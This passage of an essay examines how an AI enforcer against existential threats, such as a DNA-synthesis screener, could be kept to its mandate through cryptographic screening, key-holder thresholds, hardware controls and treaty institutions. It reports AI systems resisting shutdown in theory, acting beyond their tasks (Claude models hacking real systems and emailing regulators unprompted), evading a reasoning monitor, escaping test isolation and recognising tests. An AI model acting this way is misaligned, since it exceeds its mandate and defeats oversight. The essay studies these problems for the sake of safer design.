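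Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI that competes with rivals of roughly equal power. His AI nanny would have no such rivals. This is unconvincing because the calculation above depends only on the controllers being able to turn the system off, and involves no rival.

A better reply is that the argument depends on the AI's goal. A system that minimises deaths over the coming decades has reasons to stay switched on, whereas one that only compares each order with a list and reports the result may have none. But developers would have to produce the second kind reliably, and a system that never plans ahead may struggle to catch a customer who splits a virus into twenty orders.

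### Creep by the controllers

Even a perfectly obedient enforcer could spread, and its obedience would make that easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three risks:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law.
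- Someone who helps to build a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems that it helps to design.
- A few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI, and use it to plan, persuade or attack in ways nobody else can match.

An AI enforcer would raise all three. It would already have surveillance and coercive powers, and states would have built it to overcome resistance. A secret loyalty could be hard to spot, because an enforcer that closed an opposition politician's laboratory on a plausible suspicion would appear to be doing its job. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so these arguments are about what AI could make possible. Conspirators would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the AI with power after removing the people who could have checked it.

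A milder case shows how a developer can change what a system does without its users seeing the change. In 2026 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Fable 5 model that limited its help with AI development. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the company's document as saying that these safeguards, unlike those for biology and hacking, would "not be visible to the user". The policy was public, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the policy was the cause. Anthropic backed down after researchers protested.

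Controllers may be able to expand an AI enforcer's mission without changing its software. Anthropic's September 2026 test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. An enforcer with the same weakness might start drug searches if an official falsely told it that the treaty states had approved them.

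Any widening could then last a very long time. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI that can do all the mental work people do could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the world's main powers gave it the means to defend itself. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors read the founding texts differently. An AI institution could store its goals digitally, keep many copies, compare them to correct errors, and consult an unaltered copy of the original system whenever a new case was unclear.

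If developers could give an AI enforcer stable goals, that stability would be excellent protection against gradual creep, though this is a claim about what is feasible, not what is likely. But it would preserve mistakes and earlier extensions of the enforcer's powers just as well. Hungary's emergency ended after voters replaced the government, but a new government would make much less difference to an enforcer that no longer needed anyone's consent.

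### What current models do beyond their instructions

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and behaviour in tests, for Claude Opus 4. In one test the model worked as an assistant in a simulated drug company. While looking into a simple question from a simulated user, it found evidence that executives were planning to hide serious side effects in a clinical trial. It emailed American regulators and a news organisation before the user could intervene.

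Nobody had asked the model to report wrongdoing, but its instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience. Anthropic said the behaviour had appeared only in tests that combined broad tool access with such instructions. The system card also warned that these interventions could misfire if the model saw incomplete or misleading information.

Anthropic also used an automated classifier to search 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), compared with 42, 45 and 36 for three other models. The conversations included many traps and provocations, so 14% is not a rate for ordinary use. The system card also mentions a milder form of creep, in which the model tended to tidy up a whole piece of code when a user had asked for one specific change.

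By 2026 some models had gone beyond their tasks on real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four incidents from hacking exercises in which Claude models had to find hidden text on a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, and nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

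In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and used it to publish malicious software on a public site that programmers rely on. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise covered it.

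Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. In the terms used for human agencies, the models kept the same purpose but greatly widened their targets and means. This supports part of Omohundro's argument, because a model had reasons to acquire money and accounts even when its task was a narrow puzzle.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic then used the logs to rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with stronger clues that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task. In reruns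 of the Opus 4.7 incident, by contrast, hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead, so a clearly stated mandate does restrain some models.

Logs have weaknesses too. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. That July, OpenAI also disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 AI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged messages, 700 of them joined an attack, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

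### What the tests can show about an enforcer

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. Tests like this show that a behaviour exists and allow rough comparisons between models, but they can't provide a failure rate for an enforcer, which would have different training, safeguards and instructions.

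Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an earlier system card, reports that failures on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only slightly behind Mythos Preview in general behaviour, but noted that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions. Anthropic says it saw no sign of misconduct as severe as the incident in its checks before release. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

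Models also increasingly recognise tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

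Even a model that couldn't recognise tests could get a perfect score and still make many mistakes in use. If an enforcer made no mistakes in 1,000 realistic trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At 10 million orders a year, that would mean up to about 30,000 wrong decisions.

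## Can an AI enforcer be built so that it cannot do more?

Engineers can keep an enforcer from reading certain data or taking certain actions, and a working system for screening DNA orders already does some of this. But the enforcer's controllers could always rebuild it without those limits. The best way to judge a limit is therefore by how many people would have to agree to remove it, what they would have to build, and whether anyone else would notice.

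Two hypothetical versions of the DNA-synthesis enforcer would differ in what they can read. One would receive every order in full, with the customer's name, and have instructions to look only for pandemic pathogens. The other would receive scrambled fragments that it could compare with a list of pathogens but couldn't read. The controllers could switch the first to drug enforcement by typing a new instruction. To switch the second, they would need a new list, and they still wouldn't learn who had ordered what. The first version's limit also depends entirely on the AI's behaviour, which tests can't yet guarantee.

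### Limits on what it receives

Bostrom sketched a safer kind of surveillance in 2019. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed. He thought such a system might be effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but left open how likely anyone was to achieve it.

This approach is called structured transparency. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. Most inspection reveals more than it needs to. A driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their address, and anyone who copies the licence can reuse the information. An inspector who is given full access in order to prevent misuse could also abuse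 that access.

Trask and colleagues break the problem into five parts, which would apply to the DNA-synthesis enforcer as follows:

- Input privacy: the enforcer checks orders without being able to read them.
- Output privacy: nobody can work out the rest of an order from the enforcer's answer.
- Input verification: the enforcer can confirm that an order came from a genuine company.
- Output verification: outsiders can confirm that the enforcer ran the agreed search.
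- Flow governance: nobody can change the search without the consent of the people entitled to decide.

Flow governance matters most for mission creep, because the other four conditions only hold a system to its current rule. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic". An enforcer that searched for patent infringers could satisfy all five conditions if the right people had approved the change to its rule.

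The closest existing system to the DNA-synthesis enforcer is SecureDNA, a free screening service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it checks an order without reading it:

1. Software at the synthesis company cuts the order into short overlapping stretches. An order of 1,000 DNA letters contains 971 different stretches of 30 letters.
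2. The software disguises each stretch with a random number and sends it to several key servers. Each server holds one share of a secret key and applies it without learning what the stretch says.
3. The company's software removes the random number, which leaves a fingerprint of the stretch that nobody could have computed without the key servers.
4. A database compares these fingerprints with those of known hazards, and answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

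The key is essential because the stretches are short. With an ordinary fingerprinting method, anyone could fingerprint millions of likely sequences and look for matches, which would reveal customers' orders and the list of hazards. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many fingerprints anyone can make.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It refused 0.41% of the sequences, and every gene it refused was closely related to a listed hazard. They estimate that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. The designers ran these tests themselves, but the results show that private screening is fast and cheap enough for everyday use.

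It takes little computing power because comparing fingerprints is a very simple computation. Proving by cryptography alone what a large AI model has done is much harder, and Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes such methods as "egregiously expensive". A more practical option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, which the chip uses to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. Each party can check the signature for itself, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that the guarantee fails if the secrets leak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts how researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's earlier enclaves. The treaty states would also have to trust the company that made the chips.

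Deleting old orders would limit the enforcer further. The exposure notification apps protected people by never creating a central list of contacts, and checking short stretches of genetic sequence allows something similar. The enforcer would have less need to store old orders, because it would check each piece of a listed virus separately, even if a customer spread the pieces over twenty orders.

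Baum and colleagues nevertheless mention a reason to keep the fingerprints. Trusted parties could hold the old keys and release them after a catastrophe, so that investigators could search past orders for the source. A drugs agency could ask for the same keys to run its own search. If the system changed its key every two weeks and the key-holders destroyed each old one, nobody could run either search.

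### Limits on what it can do

An enforcer that can only hold a parcel can't freeze a bank account, whatever its instructions say. But its designers have to decide what happens if it stops working. If DNA synthesis companies may ship any order the enforcer doesn't block, an attacker could knock it offline and then place an order. If they must wait for its approval, a breakdown would halt DNA synthesis everywhere, and whoever could switch the enforcer off would have enormous leverage over everyone who needs synthetic DNA.

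Requiring several key-holders to approve an action has a similar trade-off. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 10% chance of agreeing to a misuse and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders agree to a misuse | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

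These figures assume that the holders act independently, but allied governments would not. Even so, they are a reason to use different thresholds for different decisions. Three signatures could keep the existing search running, while any change to it would need all five.

A proposal for AI chips works much this way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. If someone forced the case open, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as allowing the chip to send a certain AI model only to approved machines. Under the basic scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a new set of rules would need the signature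 of every approving state, but a majority could extend the existing set.

Petrie and colleagues also explain how to build a reliable off switch. An order to stop can fail because whoever controls the machine can block the message. A chip whose licence expires every few months stops unless somebody renews it. Whoever renews the licence could therefore shut down an enforcer running on such chips without its cooperation, by letting the licence expire. The enforcer might still try to persuade them to renew it, or copy itself to ordinary chips.

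Hardware can control which program runs and where its results go, but it can't detect what the results are for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for flaws in software. The chip can't detect whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them.

These chips also don't exist yet. Ansari rates the sealed devices and built-in off switches as still needing research and development, and rates joint approval of AI training by several parties as speculative, with no prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that chips that measure their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. SecureDNA's split key is much further along because it protects a far simpler operation.

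### Limits on what it aims at

An enforcer that only compares each order with a list has less reason to seek power than one told to prevent pandemics. Designers could also penalise the AI for side effects. If it lost one point for holding a parcel and a thousand for closing a laboratory, it would close a laboratory only when the benefit was very large.

Preventing a pandemic is itself an enormous effect on the world, so the penalty would have to ignore the effects people want and count all the others. Somebody would need to specify in advance which effects are wanted. A penalty set too high would also stop the enforcer from ever acting.

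Lawyers have proposed a different limit. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. An agent would refuse an illegal order, as some American officials did over warrantless surveillance in 2004. The paper calls agents that lack this restraint "AI henchmen". Earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and reason about them directly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

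An AI enforcer that follows the law would resist a corrupt official much better than it would resist a legislature. When Congress extended section 702 to drug trafficking, the new searches became lawful, so the AI would have carried them out. It would probably also have collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, because a court had approved the government's reading of the statute.

The enforcer would also have to obey the law without taking on the general goal of enforcing it. An enforcer as eager to report wrongdoing as Claude Opus 4 was in the simulated pharmaceutical company might report drug offences on its own initiative.

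Recent models don't keep to such limits reliably enough for training to be the only safeguard. Stating the mandate clearly helps, but even Anthropic's newer models did severe harm in about 30% of runs in its simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic designed that exercise to provoke misconduct, and an enforcer would attract people trying to do the same.

### A design for the DNA-synthesis enforcer

The best design would therefore rely mainly on what the enforcer receives and what it can do, with training as an extra protection. It could work like this:

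- Input: the enforcer receives fingerprints of short stretches of DNA and a certificate identifying the company. The company keeps the customer's name and the readable order.
- Output: it tells the company either "release" or "hold", and tells nobody else anything. Human reviewers deal with held orders.
- Keys: five independent bodies each have one share of the key. Any three can keep the search running, but all five must sign a change to the list or the software. How the treaty states appoint these bodies matters as much as the cryptography.
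- Exemptions: a laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus attaches a digital token from its biosafety officer, as SecureDNA already allows.

This enforcer could no longer close a laboratory, which was one of its original powers. The treaty body would have to ask a national court to do that.

SecureDNA itself gives out more information than this. It adds notes on export restrictions, and it identifies the hazard an order matched if that hazard is publicly known. Its list includes export-controlled toxins and every known virus that makes people ill, most of which couldn't cause a catastrophe. A list this broad is sensible for a service that helps companies obey the law, but it shows that excellent privacy protection doesn't keep a list short.

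Suppose the treaty states now want to use the enforcer against drugs. How hard that is depends on what they want to find.

| New use | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Finding genes that let yeast make opioids | New entries on the list, with five signatures |
| Finding orders for the chemicals that drug makers use | Data from chemical suppliers, new software, and probably a new treaty |
| Learning who ordered a gene | The company's own records, which the police may already be able to demand |
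| Searching orders from past years | The old fingerprints and keys, if anyone kept them |

The enforcer can't look for chemicals because it receives no information about them. Opioid genes would be much easier to look for, since they are DNA like everything else it checks, and only the list keeps it from finding them.

SecureDNA's designers wanted scientists to be able to add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the people who run the servers, or even to other contributors. This keeps dangerous knowledge secret, but a contributor could also add an opioid gene to the list without revealing it. Splitting the key among several servers doesn't split control of the whole system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single foundation generates the key, issues the root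 certificates and releases the software.

The treaty could protect the list by adapting one of SecureDNA's steps. To avoid false alarms, SecureDNA removes any fragment that also occurs in harmless DNA. The states could publish a set of genes that must always pass, including those for making opioids and those covered by patents, and the software would reject any list entry that matched one. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar "bill of rights" for AI chips, listing computations that the chips would always allow. That would be harder to do, because harmless computations are difficult to define precisely, while checking whether two DNA sequences match is easy.

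### New threats, updates and collusion

A list can't include a threat that nobody has foreseen. Baum and colleagues expect SecureDNA to become less effective as software gets better at designing new proteins, because a designed sequence may do something dangerous without resembling any known hazard. Recognising the danger might take a general AI, which would have to read the sequence and could also recognise many other things.

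The treaty states could restrict such an AI to orders unlike anything in public databases. It could run in a secure enclave with no internet connection, never receive the customer's name, erase its memory after each order, and answer only "release" or "hold for 72 hours". They could also cap the number of holds per year. With 10 million orders a year and a cap of 1,000, even a model that had gone completely wrong could delay only 0.01% of them. But once the model reached the cap, it could not hold a dangerous order.

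An enforcer that needed general intelligence could therefore still have limits on its memory and actions, but it could not work with unreadable input or a precise list. All of these restrictions depend on synthetic DNA coming from a limited number of companies and machines. An enforcer meant to detect every possible existential threat, like Bostrom's Panopticon or Goertzel's nanny, would need so many kinds of data and ways to intervene that little would be left to restrict.

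Software updates are a more general problem, because an update can remove any limit that exists only in software, including the set of protected genes and the rule requiring five signatures. Forbidding updates would be worse, because flaws could not be fixed. For example, Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA's key servers and database could not verify who was contacting them, and the developers fixed this in version 1.1.0.

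*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a compromise in which rules could only become more permissive over time. This would prevent new searches for drugs, but also for new pathogens. The designers could instead build only the protected genes into permanent circuitry, and accept that they could not correct mistakes in them later. Limits that come from missing equipment or data are harder to remove. No update can recover a key once every copy is destroyed, or give the enforcer chemical suppliers' orders unless the suppliers start sending them.

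Key-holders can also collude. If they can change the rules without unanimous consent, a majority could aim a rule at one state's laboratories, so powerful states would probably insist on a veto. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but it lets each holder demand concessions before signing, as American politicians did when section 702 came up for renewal. Letting three of the five holders continue the existing search would at least keep such a dispute from shutting down the defence against pandemics.

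If all five holders publicly agree to extend the search to drugs, we should not expect engineering to stop them. A secret agreement is more dangerous. To guard against this, synthesis machines could refuse any software that the treaty body had not published, so that programmers everywhere could inspect each change. Part of the list would still have to be secret, but outsiders could test it. For example, a university could order a few opioid genes every month and see whether the enforcer held them. This test would miss an enforcer that released the order and quietly alerted the police, so independent inspectors would also have to check that the enforcer could contact only the company.

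## Which institutions could hold an AI enforcer to its mandate?

An AI enforcer would need several institutions that can block one another, with strict rules for changing its purpose and quicker rules for updating its list of dangers. The historical evidence is stronger for some of these institutions than for others, and the most detailed treaty proposal for advanced AI leaves several of them out.

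### Who detects, who judges and who acts

Poole Borough Council authorised its own surveillance, carried it out and then judged the results. Nuclear inspection divides these jobs. IAEA inspectors look for missing material, the agency's Board decides whether to report a state to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force. None of them can easily take on a new purpose alone, but dividing the jobs can also lead to deadlock, as it did with Iran in 2026.

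Euratom's inspectorate has stayed narrow although it both finds violations and punishes them. Companies can challenge it in court, so an independent judge probably matters more than separating inspectors from the people who act on their findings. The DNA-synthesis enforcer could hold a parcel while a panel of scientists and judges decided, within days, whether to release it, and only a national court could close a laboratory. The delay would do little harm because nobody could use the parcel's contents while it was held. An enforcer that had to stop an experiment already under way could not wait as long.

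### Keeping evidence out of other cases

If no court could admit the enforcer's data in a drugs trial, drug agencies would have less reason to ask for it. Western Australia's parliament adopted such a ban for its check-in app, while Singapore's parliament made exceptions for serious crimes. An absolute ban lets some criminals escape, but exceptions tend to grow. GEDmatch, the genealogy website, added robbery to its list of exceptions within about a year.

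A ban on evidence also has to cover leads. The police in Mainz who obtained a pub's guest data were looking for witnesses, not evidence. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on tips from intelligence intercepts and telling agents to hide where the tips came from. The agents then rebuilt the case from other evidence, a practice called parallel construction. Preventing this would require giving defendants a right to find out whether a case against them began with information from the enforcer.

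### A standing opponent and a bill for mistakes

A standing opponent with full access to the enforcer's logs and its list would argue against the enforcer in every important case. The American surveillance court had no such opponent when it approved bulk phone collection. Given what happened to the American privacy board, the controllers should not be able to choose or dismiss this person. The states most suspicious of the enforcer could appoint the opponent for a fixed term. Russia acted much like such an opponent, to some effect, in the IAEA's dispute over its state-level concept.

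A hostile appointee with full access might also steal the list of pathogens, much as American intelligence exploited the UN commission in Iraq. Reading the files in a secure room, without taking copies, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Compensating customers whose harmless orders are held would make new uses of the enforcer more expensive and so less tempting. If the enforcer held 100 such orders a day, about the most that SecureDNA's designers expected, and each customer received $500, compensation would total about $18 million a year. If drug searches tripled the number of holds, the total would rise to about $55 million, and whoever asked for those searches could be made to pay the difference. Taking the money from the enforcer's own budget would be a mistake, because its managers could then save money by releasing suspicious orders.

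### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. People, not an AI, would enforce the 2025 draft, but its purpose is close to "existential threats only".

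The 2025 draft would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below what some leading models of 2025 needed, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of chip clusters worth more than roughly $500,000 would have to move them to declared sites.

Inspectors would have strong powers. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Inspectors could also visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the United States and China both agreed, so either could block a visit to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

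The rules on secondary use are weaker. Inspectors on these visits may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, and "does not filter or withhold information". This is meant to help them check compliance, but the article on information doesn't forbid them to use the French company's code for anything else. The articles on inspections, disputes and force also provide no standing opponent, and no compensation for a company whose training run inspectors wrongly stop.

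Member states could use force as a last resort, including cyberattacks and air strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues try to limit such attacks by requiring a state to publish its reasons, stop once the threat has gone, and not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. A council would review each attack afterwards. But the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself.

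The same two governments could amend the treaty by consensus, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it. Either government could also block an attempt to widen the treaty, but consensus would not prevent an expansion both wanted, such as tracking dissident programmers.

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it pursued superintelligence. These limits on withdrawal follow from the premise that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. So state consent, which did much to keep nuclear inspection narrow, would hardly restrain this treaty once a state had joined. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present race is worse because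 it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

They also mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, an option that would suit an AI enforcer. If rivals held such switches over an enforcer, no government could turn it against the others for long. But a government planning a biological attack could switch it off first, and other governments could threaten to do so to win concessions. It would be safer to let any one state suspend an added task, such as drug searches, but require three of the five key-holders to agree before stopping the search for pathogens.

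### A danger that isn't on the list

Suppose biologists discover that a gene nobody had worried about makes a common cold virus deadly, and someone orders the gene a week later. If adding the gene to the enforcer's list requires a treaty amendment, the decision could take decades, as the slow spread of the IAEA's Additional Protocol suggests. But if the enforcer's staff can add whatever they like, they can also add genes for making opioids, which would take the enforcer beyond existential threats.

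The Chemical Weapons Convention partly avoids this dilemma. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and separately lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which wasn't on the lists. Using it was already illegal, but members didn't agree to list Novichoks until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, which would be far too slow for a DNA order.

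The design in the previous section requires all five key-holders to sign any change to the list. Suppose each has a 90% chance of agreeing to add a real pathogen and, because drug enforcement is popular, a 50% chance of agreeing to add an opioid gene. Suppose a drugs agency proposes the opioid gene every year.

| Signatures needed | Pathogen added at the first vote | Opioid gene added at the first vote | Opioid gene added within 20 yearly votes |
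|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 19% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 3% | 47% |

These figures treat every holder and every year as independent, so they overstate what persistence alone can achieve. But people who want an extra use can keep trying and need approval only once, whereas the response to a new pathogen must be approved on the first request. Requiring more signatures therefore obstructs the defence more, and prevents creep less, than the table's first two columns suggest.

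Limiting what can be listed works better. Permanently protected genes, such as those for making opioids, can't be listed no matter how many signatures there are, so the states can safely use an easier vote for everything else. Four signatures might then be enough to list a pathogen. Only a treaty amendment that each state ratified for itself could change the protected genes or the enforcer's purpose.

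Emergencies need a faster procedure. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change some limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Three key-holders could have a similar power to list a sequence for 30 days. The treaty would have to bar them from relisting the same sequence after that, or they could renew the listing every month, as American presidents renew emergencies every year. A real pathogen might then come off the list because two key-holders refused to sign. No voting rule removes that risk without letting somebody extend the list alone.

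Leaving a limit unchanged isn't always safe either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model that would take 243 times as much computation to train today. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as computing power, though research is a much vaguer thing for inspectors to look for.

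### Build it early, never, or in pieces

Bostrom argues for building surveillance capacity early because a new technology might give only hours or days of warning, while a worldwide system would take years to build. Negotiation is slow too. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades in fear of nuclear war without getting rid of the weapons. States could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

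The record gives this argument mixed support. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of September 11, and few members probably foresaw the bulk collection of phone records. But governments also found new uses for laws they already had, such as the 1944 health law used for the Title 42 border expulsions. And most of Britain's Coronavirus Act, which was also passed in a hurry, expired on time.

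The writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey that rule for many years, but the system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and a later government could use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence. The use of airport photographs to identify people on American streets supports his argument. Britain's deletion of DNA profiles is evidence against it, though a government would find it harder to give up a defence against extinction.

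Whether the system is worth building depends largely on how likely it is to produce a tyranny. Suppose it would halve the 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe assumed earlier. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the system does more good than harm only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of tyranny, or about 5% over a century. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, so people who trust governments to different degrees can reasonably disagree about whether to build the system.

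Regimes that each cover a single danger have the best record. Euratom and the IAEA have kept to nuclear material. If each danger had its own enforcer, a government that captured the one for DNA synthesis would gain no control over reactors or AI chips. Separate systems can later be joined, as when the European Union connected Eurodac, its asylum fingerprint database, to its other border databases, so states would have to keep the regimes apart. Bostrom himself suggests starting with measures such as tracking biological equipment and checking who buys it.

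A regime can also end if the danger it guards against recedes. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) discusses another of Bostrom's ideas, developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Good enough air filters and vaccines might eventually make the DNA-synthesis enforcer unnecessary. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little protection of this kind, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

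Separate regimes still wouldn't cover a danger nobody had foreseen. Draft treaties could save some time, and Scher and colleagues wrote theirs partly so that leaders would have a text ready. But a draft doesn't put inspectors in place, and if there were only days of warning, Bostrom would be right that separate regimes had left the world exposed.

### Should people hand over the decision?

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep the final say. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational or even unethical not to let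 it decide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei also accused rivals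 of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its original report.

Amodei's distinction between a task and a form of government is useful for an AI enforcer. Checking an order against an agreed list is a task, but deciding what counts as an existential threat is a form of government. Mission creep could turn the first into the second through steps that each look like one more task. The comparison with cars is less convincing, because cars make billions of journeys and anyone can compare crash rates, while fifty years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether an enforcer was better than people.

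Some writers doubt that people will stay in control, whatever the companies promise. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of institutions. He says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he wants them to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that every alternative to a handover is unstable or at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If so, the five key-holders could end up relying on AI advice to understand what they were signing, which would make their signatures a much weaker check.

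On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
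- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

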